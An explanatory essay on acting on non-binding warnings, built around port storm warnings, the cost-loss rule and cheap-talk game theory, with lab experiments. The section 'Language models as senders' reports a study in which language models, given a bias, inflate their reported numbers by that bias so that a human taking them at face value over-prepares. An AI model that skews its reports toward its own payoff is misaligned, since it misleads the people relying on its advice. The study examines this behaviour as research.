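# Non-binding warnings: when human and AI decision-makers act on them

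## What a non-binding warning is, and when ignoring it is right

A non-binding warning is a message that harm is likely or under way. Its recipient can ignore it, both legally and in practice. Most weather warnings and travel advisories are non-binding, as is a doctor's advice to stop smoking. The warner is the person, institution or machine that sends the warning, and the principal is the decision-maker who receives it and keeps the final say.

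In October 2025, as Storm Amy approached, the Met Office (the UK's national weather service) issued a yellow warning for wind and rain. In *Operational Notice No.28 of 2025*, Belfast Harbour told port users that the weather might disrupt pilotage, the guiding of ships in and out by local pilots, from Friday afternoon until Saturday night. It kept every service running, watched the conditions and asked users to allow for delays. That January, the Met Office had issued a red warning for Storm Éowyn, and the harbour had announced in *Operational Notice No.5 of 2025 Storm Eowyn* that it would suspend marine and land operations from 0700 to 1400. Both times, the Met Office supplied the warning and the harbour decided what to do. Neither decision was an error on its face. To judge either one, we need to know how likely the harm was and how much protection would have cost.

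### Orders, vetoes, threats and forecasts

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes distinguished command, where the speaker's will is the only reason to act, from counsel, where the speaker argues from the hearer's own benefit. The hearer has no obligation to follow counsel, he wrote, "because the hurt of not following it is his own", unless he has promised beforehand to follow it, which turns it into a command. Hobbes's reason fits a lone yachtsman better than a harbour master, whose mistakes can also harm crews and cargo owners. Port authorities sometimes put advice and orders in the same notice. In its *Gale/Strong Wind Warnings Forecast* (2025), Southern Ports, which runs the Port of Bunbury in Australia, suggested that ships at anchor "may" do better to move to deeper water before a gale, and required ships in port to tighten their mooring lines. In *Coast Guard sets Port Condition Zulu in Hampton Roads,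 Virginia* (2019), the U.S. Coast Guard closed the port and suspended all operations there, but only advised pleasure craft to seek safe harbour.

A veto lets someone else block the principal's choice. For example, a U.S. Coast Guard notice for Hawaii described a stage of storm preparation, port condition Yankee, at which no ship may enter the commercial port without specific approval from the officer in charge. A warning gives no one that power. The marine insurer Steamship Mutual, in *Adverse weather considerations when or near port*, quotes the international safety code under which a ship's master has "overriding authority" over safety decisions. The insurer also expects the master to act reasonably where a danger is known, and a warning can make a danger known, so a master who is free to ignore a warning can still be blamed afterwards.

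A threat concerns a harm that the speaker will cause. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* (2018), an article on the ethics of threats between states, borrows an example from Martin Gunderson. A dancer warns his partner if he says he will accidentally tread on her foot unless she keeps time, and threatens her if he says he will do it on purpose. The warner asserts a fact, while the threatener commits himself to an act. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom the article also cites, used the language of games to draw this contrast, writing that "a warning does not constitute a move". The hearer of a warning therefore has to check whether the speaker is right, while the hearer of a threat has to check whether the speaker would really do it.

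A neutral forecast gives the chance of an event and leaves the reader to judge the consequences. British weather warnings also include the expected impact. As Mu, Kaplan and Dankers explain in *Decision Making With Risk-Based Weather Warnings*, the Met Office has since 2011 placed each warning in a grid of likelihood against expected impact, and the position in the grid determines the warning's colour. The colour is a convenient headline for the public, but one colour can cover several combinations of likelihood and impact, so a harbour master who sees only "yellow" still has to work out how probable the harm is.

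### Noticing, believing, acting

Uptake is a change in what the principal does because of a warning. Suppose a harbour master reads a storm warning and keeps her tugs in port that day. She noticed the warning and may have believed it, in the sense that she raised her estimate of the chance of a storm. Noticing and believing don't count as uptake, and keeping the tugs in port doesn't either if they would have stayed there for maintenance anyway.

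A principal can fully believe a warning and reasonably carry on because protection would be too burdensome for a danger of that size, or doubt the warning and still act on it for fear of blame. Uptake can also be partial. Belfast Harbour stayed open for Storm Amy, but because of the yellow warning it published its notice and kept closer watch, precautions that took little effort and suited a moderate risk. To measure uptake, a researcher has to compare what principals do after a warning with what they would have done without one. Counting everyone who took cover on warning days would include people who would have stayed indoors anyway.

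A warning system also affects behaviour when it gives no warning. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), distinguished compliance, which is acting when a warning comes, from reliance, which is taking no precautions when none comes. A port relies on storm warnings when it leaves its tugs out and its cranes up because no storm has been forecast. Compliance is sensible if enough of the warnings are true, and reliance is sensible if danger is unlikely enough when there is no warning. A system can meet one of these conditions and fail the other.

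High compliance does not show that warnings are helping, because people also comply with invalid ones. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) reports an experiment in which students looked for a visual signal with the help of an on-off warning indicator, whose validity differed between groups. The students partly adjusted to how good the indicator was, but they kept responding to invalid warnings until the end of the experiment. Profit is a better measure than compliance, and Mu and his co-authors used it to score the decisions of 341 students at the University of Exeter. Over 60 rounds, playing for real money, the students decided whether to pay to move goods into a warehouse before a possible storm. Giving them more of the information behind each warning's colour usually improved their decisions and raised their trust in the warnings.

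### The cost-loss rule

Profit is also the basis of the simplest rule for responding to a warning. Let *p* be the probability of the harm, *C* the cost of protection, which the principal pays whether or not the harm arrives, and *L* the loss that protection prevents. Without protection the principal expects to lose *p* × *L* on average. Protection is worth buying when that figure exceeds *C*, which gives

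*p* > *C* / *L*.

The ratio *C*/*L* is the action threshold. In Palmer and Richardson's example in *Decisions, decisions…!*, precautions cost a tenth of the loss, so the principal should act whenever the probability is above 10%. If precautions prevent only part of the damage, *L* is the part they prevent, so precautions that cost the same but prevent only half the damage have a threshold of 20%.

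The rule applies when the principal cares about average cost and has counted everything relevant. A harbour master who leaves out the losses of other people's crews will set *L* too low and her threshold too high. She can then be wrong to ignore a warning even when her own calculation supports ignoring it.

A warning enters the rule only through *p*. How far it should move *p* depends on three numbers. The base rate is how often the harm occurs at all, say on 2% of days. The hit rate is the share of harmful days on which a warning comes, say 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless days on which a warning comes anyway, say 5%. (A storm that does no damage because the port closed in time is a hit; a false alarm is a warning sent when the harm was not going to occur.) Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

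P(storm | warning) = (0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27%

P(storm | silence) = (0.02 × 0.10) / (0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 0.2%.

The same calculation is easier to follow in days. Out of 10,000 days, 200 have a storm, and the warner catches 180 of them. The other 9,800 days are calm, and the warner gives a false alarm on 5% of those, or 490 days. Of the 670 warnings, 180 are true, so their precision (the share that are true) is about 27%, even though the warner catches 90% of storms. Calm days are so much more common than storms that even a 5% error rate on them produces more false alarms than true warnings.

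Suppose two ports receive this warning, and an unprotected storm would cost either of them £400,000. The first would lose £40,000 by closing for a day, so its threshold is 10%. The second handles more traffic and would lose £160,000, so its threshold is 40%. After the warning, each port faces an expected loss of about £107,000 if it stays open. That is more than the first would lose by closing but less than the second would, so only the first should close. The ports can agree about the weather and the warner and still choose differently, without either being reckless or timid.

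The difference adds up over many days. The table shows the total cost of three policies over 10,000 days, in multiples of the loss from one storm without protection.

| Action threshold | Never protect | Always protect | Protect when warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200 | 10 | 21 |
| 2% | 200 | 200 | 33 |
| 10% | 200 | 1,000 | 87 |
| 40% | 200 | 4,000 | 288 |

For the port with the 40% threshold, obeying the warnings costs more than having no warning service, so it should ignore them. A principal with a threshold of 0.1%, someone guarding against a catastrophe with a very cheap precaution, should also ignore them and protect every day, even when no warning is issued. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) gives general conditions under which following warnings beats both always protecting and never protecting. With the numbers used here, those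 conditions hold for thresholds between about 0.2% and 27%, the two probabilities from Bayes' rule. The Australian weather research body CAWCR notes in its guidance on checking forecasts that the saving, relative to what perfect warnings would save, is greatest for a principal whose threshold equals the base rate. Here the base rate is 2%, and at that threshold the imperfect warnings deliver 85% of the possible saving.

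Robert Matthews of Aston University applied this reasoning to umbrellas. Times Higher Education reported that rain falls in Britain in only about one hour in twelve, so forecasts that are 83% accurate are more than twice as likely to be wrong as right when they predict a shower. Matthews concluded that walkers should ignore them. The arithmetic holds if the 83% applies equally to wet and dry hours, in which case about 31% of predicted showers arrive. But whether to ignore the forecast also depends on the walker's threshold for taking an umbrella. Someone who minds a soaking more than four times as much as carrying an umbrella has a threshold below 25%, and should take one when a shower is forecast.

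A principal may also care about more than average losses. Stephenson considers a month of daily decisions with a storm chance of one in thirty and a threshold of 10%, using a forecasting system that can be set to warn more or less readily. Average losses are lowest with a false-alarm rate of 8%. If the aim is instead to limit losses in very bad months, measured by the monthly total exceeded only one time in a hundred, the best rate is 23%. Warning more readily adds small costs from false alarms but reduces the chance of a large loss from a missed storm. A firm that one bad month would bankrupt can therefore have good reason to act on warnings that a larger firm with the same costs would ignore.

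### Warner and principal as players in a game

The analysis so far treats the hit rate and the false-alarm rate as fixed. But a person or institution that sends warnings partly chooses these rates, so the principal has to consider how the warner is choosing them. Game theory is the study of such situations, in which one party's best action depends on what the other does.

The warner has private information because it has seen the instrument readings and the harbour master has not. A strategy is a plan for every case that might come up. The warner's strategy specifies what to send after each reading, and the harbour master's specifies what to do after a warning and after silence. A player's strategy is a best response if no alternative would do better on average, given the other player's strategy and the player's own beliefs. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, both players use best responses,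 and the harbour master's beliefs are the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives based on the warner's actual behaviour.

Suppose the port with the 10% threshold closes when warned, and a warner that also wants the port's costs to be low reports its readings truthfully. If the warner hid an alarming reading, the port would stay open, saving £40,000 but facing an expected loss of £107,000. If it invented a warning on a quiet day, the port would spend £40,000 to avoid an expected loss of under £1,000. Neither side gains by changing its plan, so this is an equilibrium. With the 40% port, there is also an equilibrium in which the warner reports truthfully and the port always stays open. The port then ignores honest, accurate warnings, and neither side is making a mistake.

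The harbour master of the second port does make a mistake if she confuses the hit rate with the precision and believes that 90% of warnings come true. Closing is then a best response to her belief, but the belief does not match what the warner does, and her loss in the table is 288 instead of 200.

A warner might instead send a warning every day, whatever the instruments show. The warnings then carry no information, the probability of a storm stays at 2%, and even the port with the 10% threshold should stay open. Since the port ignores the warnings, the warner gains nothing by becoming more careful. (A silent day never comes, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the harbour master should believe on one; the equilibrium holds if she would treat silence as uninformative too.) So the same port, with the same instruments behind its warnings, can be in an equilibrium where it rightly acts on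 them or in one where it rightly ignores them. If the warner's interests are far enough from the port's, only the second may exist.

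## Cheap talk: what a warner with different interests can convey

Most warnings take almost no money or effort to send. Economists call them cheap talk when they also bind nobody and the recipient cannot verify them on arrival. Wolitzky's (2024) MIT lecture notes, *Cheap Talk*, describe two extreme cases. If warner and principal would always choose the same response to the same danger, there is an equilibrium in which the warner tells everything it knows. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, no message can make the principal better off. Most warners fall between these extremes. For example, a weather office that is blamed for missed storms and loses nothing when a port closes wants ports to be somewhat too careful, but it does not want them to close in good weather.

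### Why a biased warner is vague

The Crawford-Sobel model, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), covers the intermediate case. In its standard example, put in terms of storms, a warner learns the severity of the next storm, a number *x* equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The warner sends a message, and the harbour master then picks a level of precaution *a*. Her loss is (*a* − *x*)², so she wants precautions to match the storm. The warner's loss is (*a* − *x* − *b*)², so the warner wants them higher than she does by a fixed amount *b*, the bias. Both know *b*.

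Fully honest reporting cannot last here. Suppose the harbour master took exact reports at face value, the warner's bias was 0.05 and the storm's severity was 0.50. An honest report would lead her to take precautions of 0.50. The warner would prefer 0.55 and could get it by reporting 0.55. The harbour master would expect this exaggeration, so she would be wrong to take exact reports at face value.

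Vague reports can still be credible, because when the warner has only a few broad messages to choose from, exaggerating means moving to the next message up, which may raise precautions by more than the warner wants. In every equilibrium of the model, the warner in effect divides the scale into intervals, with boundaries 0 = *t*₀ < *t*₁ < … < *t*ₙ = 1, and reveals only which interval the storm falls in. The harbour master responds with the midpoint of that interval, her best guess at *x*.

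The boundaries have to sit where the warner has no reason to shift them. A warner that sees a storm exactly at boundary *tᵢ* wants precautions of *tᵢ* + *b*, and must be indifferent between the message below and the message above. The two midpoints must therefore be equally far from *tᵢ* + *b*:

*tᵢ* + *b* − (*tᵢ*₋₁ + *tᵢ*)/2 = (*tᵢ* + *tᵢ*₊₁)/2 − *tᵢ* − *b*.

Rearranging gives

*tᵢ*₊₁ − *tᵢ* = (*tᵢ* − *tᵢ*₋₁) + 4*b*.

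Each interval is wider than the one below it by 4*b*. With *N* intervals that together fill the scale, the lowest has length [1 − 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*]/*N*. That length must be positive, so *N* intervals are possible only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

The largest *N* that passes this test is the greatest number of distinct messages the warner can credibly use. The harbour master's average loss follows from the interval lengths. A storm falls in an interval of length *ℓ* with probability *ℓ*, and the variance within it is *ℓ*²/12, so the interval adds *ℓ*³/12 to her loss. Summing over the intervals gives

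1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

The warner's average loss is the same figure plus *b*².

If *b* = 1/20, a division into three intervals passes the test (12/20 is below 1), but a division into four does not (24/20 is above 1). The three intervals have lengths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53.

| Message | Severity of the storm | Precautions chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Moderate | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
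| Severe | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

The harbour master's average loss is 0.016, against 0.083 if she heard nothing, so even this imprecise advice removes about four fifths of her loss. The "severe" message covers more than half the scale and is four times as wide as the "mild" one. An alarmist can be precise when it reassures, because reassurance runs against its bias, but it has to be vague when it raises the alarm. A storm of 0.5 and a storm of 1.0 therefore get the same message and the same precautions, although the warner knows which is coming. The harbour master can't solve this by trusting a fourth message reserved for the worst storms, because the warner would then use it for lesser ones as well.

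As the bias *b* grows, the number of messages falls. Once *b* reaches 1/4, even two intervals are impossible and the warner can convey nothing. Under more general assumptions than the uniform example, Crawford and Sobel proved that the equilibrium with the most intervals is better for both sides, judged before the warner learns the state, and that the recipient does better in it as interests move closer together. Their existence proof had a flaw that went uncorrected for decades. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, gave a counterexample to statements in the proof and a correct proof of the theorem, which is true as stated. According to Wolitzky, the error concerned the step from an equilibrium with *N* intervals to one with *N* − 1. In the uniform example this step is immediate, since if *N* passes the test above, so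 does every smaller number.

### One warning, two responses

A harbour master often has only two options, to close the port or keep it open. *Cheap Talk*, Smith's lecture slides from Stanford, solves a two-action game in which the recipient's threshold is one half, and the same method works for any threshold. Let *p*, the probability of a damaging storm, be equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Only the warner sees *p*. The harbour master's threshold for closing the port is *r*, and the warner would like it closed whenever *p* is above *s*.

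With two possible responses, only two messages matter. If the harbour master obeys warnings, the warner will send one whenever *p* exceeds *s*, whatever her own threshold may be. A warning then means that *p* lies between *s* and 1, with an average of (1 + *s*)/2, and silence means that *p* lies between 0 and *s*, with an average of *s*/2. She does well to close on a warning and stay open on silence only if

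(1 + *s*)/2 ≥ *r* and *s*/2 ≤ *r*.

An alarmist warner has *s* below *r*, so the silence condition always holds, and whether a port should obey depends only on the condition on warnings. If *s* = 0.2, the warner sends a warning on 80% of days, and the average storm chance on those days is 0.6. A port with a threshold of 0.55 should close each time, though it knows that on some of those days it would have stayed open if it could see *p*. Measured in multiples of the loss from one storm, this port's average daily loss is 0.50 if it never closes, 0.55 if it always closes and 0.46 if it obeys. A warner that shared the port's threshold would reduce the loss to 0.40, so obeying the alarmist achieves about two fifths of the possible reduction. A port with a threshold of 0.7 should ignore the warnings, because its average daily loss is 0.58 if it obeys and still 0.50 if it stays open.

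The first port closes on 80% of days, exactly as the alarmist wants, although the port's own interests call for closure on only 45%. In the Crawford-Sobel model, by contrast, the harbour master corrects for the warner's bias, and the average level of precaution stays at 0.5 in every equilibrium. Smith concludes more generally that senders can distort a recipient's actions when her options are limited, but not when she can adjust her actions freely.

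Promising to warn less often would win over the second port only if the alarmist also had commitment, some way of being held to its promise. If it warned only when *p* was above 0.5, the average chance of a storm after a warning would be 0.75, and the port should close. Both sides would be better off than they are when the port ignores every warning. But without commitment, the alarmist would break the promise if the port believed it. The alarmist wants closure at any chance above 0.2, and a warning would bring closure about, so it would also warn at chances between 0.2 and 0.5. The average chance after a warning would then be 0.6 again, and the port would be wrong to believe the promise.

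A reluctant warner, such as a terminal operator that loses trade whenever the port closes, has *s* above *r*. The port can safely comply with its warnings, which come only when the danger is extreme, but may not be able to rely on its silence. With an alarmist warner, compliance is the problem instead. If the reluctant operator has *s* = 0.8, its silence means an average storm chance of *s*/2, or 0.4. A port with a threshold of 0.45 can then stay open when it hears no warning, but one with a threshold of 0.3 should close every day, even when the operator is silent, because *s*/2 exceeds *r*.

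These numbers assume an average storm chance of 50%, which makes an alarmist's warnings more persuasive than they would be for rarer dangers. For those, the warner's and the port's interests have to be much closer. Suppose low chances are far more common than high ones, with a density proportional to (1 − *p*)⁴⁸. The average chance is then 2%, and a warning means an average chance of *s* + (1 − *s*)/50. If a weather office wants ports to close at any chance above 5%, its warnings mean an average chance of about 7%, and a port with a threshold of 10% should ignore them. The port should follow them only if the office's threshold is at least 8.2%. If every chance were equally likely, a warning from the same office would mean an average chance of 52.5%, and the port should close.

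### Several equilibria from the same interests

When a warner warns every day, whatever its instruments show, and a port rightly ignores it, the two are in a babbling equilibrium. Every cheap-talk game has such an equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and have no effect. For the port with the 0.7 threshold and the alarmist with *s* = 0.2, warnings have no effect in any equilibrium. The port with the 0.55 threshold could obey the same warner in one equilibrium and ignore it in another.

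The Crawford-Sobel example with *b* = 1/20 has three equilibria, with one, two and three messages. The harbour master's average losses in them are 0.083, 0.023 and 0.016 respectively. Both sides prefer the third, but neither can bring it about alone. Words also have no fixed meaning in these games. Smith points out that senders could just as well say "tea" and "coffee", as long as recipients interpret the two words correctly.

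Theorists have looked for reasons to expect the most informative equilibrium. Wolitzky describes a test from Chen, Kartik and Sobel, which an equilibrium fails if a warner that sees no danger would gain by proving it. An alarmist has no motive to understate a danger, so its admission that there is none ought to be credible. In the example, a warner that sees a storm of severity 0 wants precautions of 0.05, and admitting the severity would bring precautions of 0. In the two-message equilibrium it gets 0.2, so it would rather admit that there is no danger. In the three-message equilibrium it gets 0.07, which is closer to what it wants than 0 is, so it has no reason to admit it. Only the three-message equilibrium passes the test.

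The test is less helpful for a port that can only open or close. If the port with the 0.55 threshold ignores all warnings, it stays open, which suits a warner that sees no danger. Babbling therefore passes the test, so a port can be stuck ignoring a warner whose advice would be useful.

### Loosening the assumptions

The harbour master has so far known exactly how biased her warner is. Suppose instead that the port with the 0.7 threshold doesn't know whether its warner shares that threshold or is the alarmist with *s* = 0.2. The honest type warns on 30% of days and the alarmist on 80%, so a warning is more likely to come from the alarmist than the alarmist's share of warners would suggest. If the two types are equally common, the average storm chance after a warning is 0.67, which is below the port's threshold, so the port should ignore it. It should obey only when it is at least 64% sure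 that the warner is honest. Because the port can't tell the two types apart, it will ignore even an honest warner below that figure and obey even an alarmist above it. Morgan and Stocken (2003) modelled an adviser whose interests may or may not match the recipient's, and later work extended their model to other kinds of uncertainty about bias. Aybas and Callander (2024), in *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, note that uncertainty about bias gives the expert some extra power in these models, but that the equilibria still consist of intervals and waste information.

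When danger has more than one dimension, a biased warner may still be able to make credible comparisons. A seller who gains only if a buyer buys something can say nothing credible about a single good, since he would praise it whatever its quality. In an example Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, the seller has two goods whose values are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. He can credibly say which is better because he doesn't care which one sells. This raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer gains too. Similarly, an inspector who always wants more money for safety cannot credibly describe the overall level of danger, but might credibly say which of two cranes is more dangerous. Wolitzky warns that equilibria of this kind may be fragile. If the seller secretly earned slightly more on one good, he would be tempted to recommend it regardless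 of quality.

Audits may expose false reports, falsifying data takes effort, and many people dislike lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008) models such deterrents as a penalty that rises with the size of the lie. In the model, nearly every warner overstates the danger, and the recipient allows for it. A warner that reported the plain truth would make the recipient underestimate the danger, so it exaggerates even though doing so brings a penalty and deceives nobody. Each level of mild danger gets its own inflated message, and the recipient can work back to the truth. Near the top of the scale the warner runs out of room to exaggerate, so dangers of different severity share the highest messages. Larger penalties shrink this region but do not eliminate it. Even a fairly scrupulous alarmist is therefore least informative about the worst dangers, as in the Crawford-Sobel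 model.

The prediction changes again if the warner can show its evidence. A weather office that can hand over its instrument readings will do so when they are alarming. If it stays silent, listeners have reason to think the readings were less alarming. An office with the next most alarming readings will therefore want to show them too, and so on down the scale. Theory predicts that this unravelling reveals everything even when the conflict of interest is large, whereas cheap talk would then reveal nothing. Kartik extends his model to connect the two.

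The Crawford-Sobel model also assumes that the warner knows only one thing the harbour master doesn't. If it named the level of precaution it prefers, she could subtract *b* to find the level she prefers. Aybas and Callander replace that single unknown number with a complicated relation between actions and outcomes. The outcomes of the available actions lie along a randomly wandering line, called a Brownian path. The expert knows the whole line, while the decision-maker knows only the outcome of doing nothing, the line's average slope and how much it tends to wander. She wants an outcome of 0 and the expert wants *b*, which is still better for her than the outcome of doing nothing.

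When the expert names the action that leads to *b*, the decision-maker learns the outcome of that action and only a little about the others. Trying a different action in the hope of reaching 0 would be a gamble, so she may do best to follow the recommendation, even though she knows it serves the expert's interests. The outcome is then the one the expert would have chosen with full authority. This equilibrium exists only if the recommendation does not reveal too much about the alternatives. Where it exists, warnings that come with specific instructions may have an advantage. A ship's master can discount an inflated figure for wind speed, but if he is told to move to a particular anchorage, he has no comparable way to work out which one he would have chosen himself.

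### A second warner

A principal who distrusts one warner may consult another. Suppose two weather offices see the same *p* and report to the port with the 0.7 threshold. One office wants closure above 0.2 and the other above 0.5, and the harbour master closes the port only if both warn. In one equilibrium, both offices warn exactly when *p* is above 0.7. At a storm chance of 0.6, both would like the port closed, but neither gains by warning alone because the port would stay open. At 0.8, an office that kept quiet would prevent a closure it wants. Wolitzky describes a general version of this arrangement, called "shooting the senders", in which the principal responds to any disagreement with an action that both senders dislike.

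The arrangement is fragile because it depends on what the harbour master believes when the offices disagree, which never happens in this equilibrium. If their instruments differ slightly, they will disagree on ordinary days, and she will have to work out what each disagreement means. If one office speaks after hearing the other, the arrangement fails. At a chance of 0.6, the first office would warn, the second would also warn to secure the closure, and the outcome would be the same as if the less biased office had advised her alone. Krishna and Morgan, in *A Model of Expertise* (2001), reached a similar result for the Crawford-Sobel setting with experts who speak in turn. They found that a second expert helps only if the two are biased in opposite directions.

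As Smith summarises Battaglini's work, two senders can often reveal everything they know if the recipient would respond to conflicting reports in a way that hurts both, but Battaglini also showed that this equilibrium fails a test of stability. If two warners share a bias and could have conferred, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

The second adviser may be a machine that the first can predict. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model an adviser whose client may also consult an AI assistant. The adviser can query the same assistant and see what it recommends, but doesn't know whether the client will. The client averages her own prior view with whatever advice she gets, weighting each by how much she trusts it. The adviser's best policy is to lean against the assistant. For every unit by which the assistant's answer falls short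 of the adviser's target, the adviser adds

(1 + 1/*w*) × *ct* / [(1 − *c*)(1 + *t*)² + *c*]

to its recommendation. Here *c* is the chance that the client consults the assistant, *w* is the adviser's weight relative to her prior view, and *t* is the assistant's weight relative to the other two combined.

Suppose an adviser wants a client to believe the chance of a storm is 60%, which is already her prior view, and the assistant says 40%. The client weighs the adviser and her prior view equally, gives the assistant as much weight as both together, and consults it half the time. The formula gives 0.4, so the adviser should add 0.4 of the 20-point gap and say 68%. The client then ends up at 64% if she doesn't consult the assistant and 52% if she does, because one recommendation can't be right for both cases. The adjustment grows with the chance that she consults the assistant, but it is largest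 when she trusts the assistant moderately, because the adviser can do little to offset a source that dominates her judgement.

Even an adviser who wants the client to reach the truth can have a reason to exaggerate here. But the client takes the recommendation as an honest if noisy reading and never asks why the adviser chose it, so this is not cheap talk in the full sense. A client who understood the policy would discount the 68%. Liu and Sinchaisri also ran an online forecasting game in which 69 participants made a first forecast about a municipal task, received advice and then made a final forecast. A simple version of the policy, which assumed that people weigh the two recommendations equally and drop their own first guess, reduced the average error compared with unadjusted advice. Some error remained, and in rounds with both AI sources people kept roughly a third of the weight on their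 first guess.

### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters have tested the Crawford-Sobel predictions by giving one participant private information and another the decision. In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, Cai and Wang (2006) found that senders revealed less as the two participants' interests diverged, as the theory predicts. But messages carried more information, and receivers relied on them more, than the most informative equilibrium allows. Average payoffs were still very close to those predicted.

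The extra trust was not necessarily a mistake. The equilibrium level of trust is the right response to a sender who plays the equilibrium strategy, but these senders revealed more than that strategy would reveal. A principal with such a warner is right to believe more than theory predicts, though it is hard for her to know when she has one.

Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, asked why people are so forthcoming. In their main game, the sender sees a colour, blue or green with equal chance, and the receiver picks X, Y or Z. On blue, X pays both players 80. On green, Y pays the receiver 80 and the sender only 10, while X pays the sender 30 and the receiver 10. Z always pays both 50, so the receiver should choose X over Z only if she is at least 57% sure of blue. If receivers believed the word "blue", senders who saw green would use it too. In equilibrium, messages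 therefore carry no information and the receiver takes Z, but participants still communicated.

Senders may tell the truth because they dislike lying or care about the other player, or because they reason only a limited number of steps about an opponent, starting from the idea that messages are true. To test these explanations, Lafky and colleagues put participants in teams of two who exchanged written opinions on how to play, which revealed their beliefs about the other side. Participants also reported private information in a task with no opponent, and they knew whether a given round counted towards their opponent's pay. Most senders responded sensibly to their own beliefs, but few held the beliefs that equilibrium requires. Truthfulness in the task without an opponent predicted little about truthfulness in the game, and knowing that the opponent's money was at stake made no detectable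 difference. A warner's honesty in these experiments therefore depended largely on what it expected the recipient to do, which is a less dependable basis for trust than a dislike of lying.

The effect also appears in other versions of the experiment, though its size depends on the set-up. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found it among Taiwanese participants in a game with five states, in which the sender had a reason to exaggerate. Behaviour in a simpler version with three states was closer to equilibrium. Minozzi and Woon (2016), in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, gave one receiver two competing senders, each with a bias that only the sender knew. Both senders exaggerated consistently, and more so over time. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* raises the concern that most experiments make participants send a number from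 the same scale as the state. This may itself encourage exaggeration, and real warners can use words.

### Language models as senders

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put language models in the warner's place. They told each model the state (a number between 0 and 1), its bias and the payoff rule, and asked for one message to a receiver. They used biases of 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. For the four positive biases, the most informative equilibrium has 7, 4, 3 and 2 messages respectively. One prompt was neutral, one told the model to maximise its own payoff and one stressed honesty. They tested eight models on 200 states for each combination of bias and prompt, and later added two more prompts, for a total of 39,569 calls.

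The models revealed far more than they would in equilibrium. On a scale from 0 (babbling) to 1 (full revelation), their informativeness averaged 0.96 at a bias of 0.01, where the equilibrium value is 0.53, and 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, where it is 0.18. These averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its replies. Informativeness fell as the bias rose, but the models typically stated the true number plus their bias rather than switching to broad intervals. The instruction to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

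Hasani Balyani and colleagues added a prompt that told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has. The four reasoning models then stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the other four almost never did. Another prompt gave an impossibly large number of intervals, and only Gemini 3.5 Flash stated the true intervals at more than a negligible rate, in 9% to 35% of its messages. GPT-5.5 did well with the correct hint, but with the wrong one it mostly sent labels that fitted the impossible number. The researchers accept that GPT-5.5 may have been reproducing a known formula rather than working out the game. They also report that their planned method of decoding messages at first hid the reasoning models' success, an error they discovered by scoring the raw text.

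Revealing everything gave the models the higher payoff in this experiment, so the results are not evidence that they are honest at their own expense. The receiver was a statistical procedure fitted to each model's past messages, so it learned to subtract any constant exaggeration. Against such a receiver, a sender that states the truth plus the bias loses only *b*², or 0.014 at a bias of 0.12, compared with 0.050 in the two-message equilibrium. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment leaves open what the models would do where vagueness earned them more. A human reader who took the model's number at face value would choose precautions too high by exactly *b*, which is the outcome the model's payoff rule rewards. She would have to know the bias to correct for it.

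## Recommendations that are followed because following pays

The port with the 0.55 threshold closes whenever the alarmist warns, even though it knows the alarmist is biased and nobody would punish it for staying open. Once it has heard the warning, closing is its best choice. Game theorists express this as an obedience constraint, which requires that no other action be better for a recipient than following the recommendation, once the recipient has worked out what it reveals.

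A port that can only close or stay open faces two such constraints, one for each recommendation. Let *q* be the base rate of storms, *h* the warner's hit rate and *f* its false-alarm rate. As before, *C* is the cost of closing and *L* the loss that closing prevents. The port should obey a recommendation to close if

*q* × *h* × (*L* − *C*) ≥ (1 − *q*) × *f* × *C*,

and a recommendation to stay open if

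(1 − *q*) × (1 − *f*) × *C* ≥ *q* × (1 − *h*) × (*L* − *C*).

The first line, the condition for compliance, compares what the port gains by closing before real storms with what it loses by closing for false alarms. With the earlier figures for storms and warnings, the port that can close for £40,000 gains an average of £6,480 a day by obeying and loses £1,960 to false alarms. The port that would lose £160,000 by closing gains £4,320 and loses £7,840. Only the first port should obey, which agrees with the cost-loss rule. The second line, the condition for reliance, holds easily at both ports.

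### A mediator without authority

Advice can also be worth following when the danger is what someone else will do. Suppose two ferries approach a narrow channel from opposite ends, and each captain can press on or slow down. The payoffs below, with the first captain's listed first, come from the game of Chicken in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010).

| | Second presses on | Second slows down |
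|---|---|---|
| First presses on | 0, 0 | 9, 3 |
| First slows down | 3, 9 | 7, 7 |

In one equilibrium without advice, each captain presses on with probability 2/5. Each averages a payoff of 5.4, and both press on 16% of the time. Now suppose a traffic controller picks one of the other three outcomes at random, with equal probability, and privately radios each captain only her own move. Both captains know how the controller picks.

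A captain who hears "press on" knows that the other has heard "slow down". Pressing on gives her 9 and slowing down gives her 7, so she follows the advice. A captain who hears "slow down" knows that the other is equally likely to have heard either message. Slowing down gives her an average of (3 + 7)/2 = 5 and pressing on gives her (0 + 9)/2 = 4.5, so she again follows the advice. Each captain averages 6.33, although the controller can't force either of them to comply. The messages must be private, because a captain who overheard the controller telling both ferries to slow down would press on and get 9.

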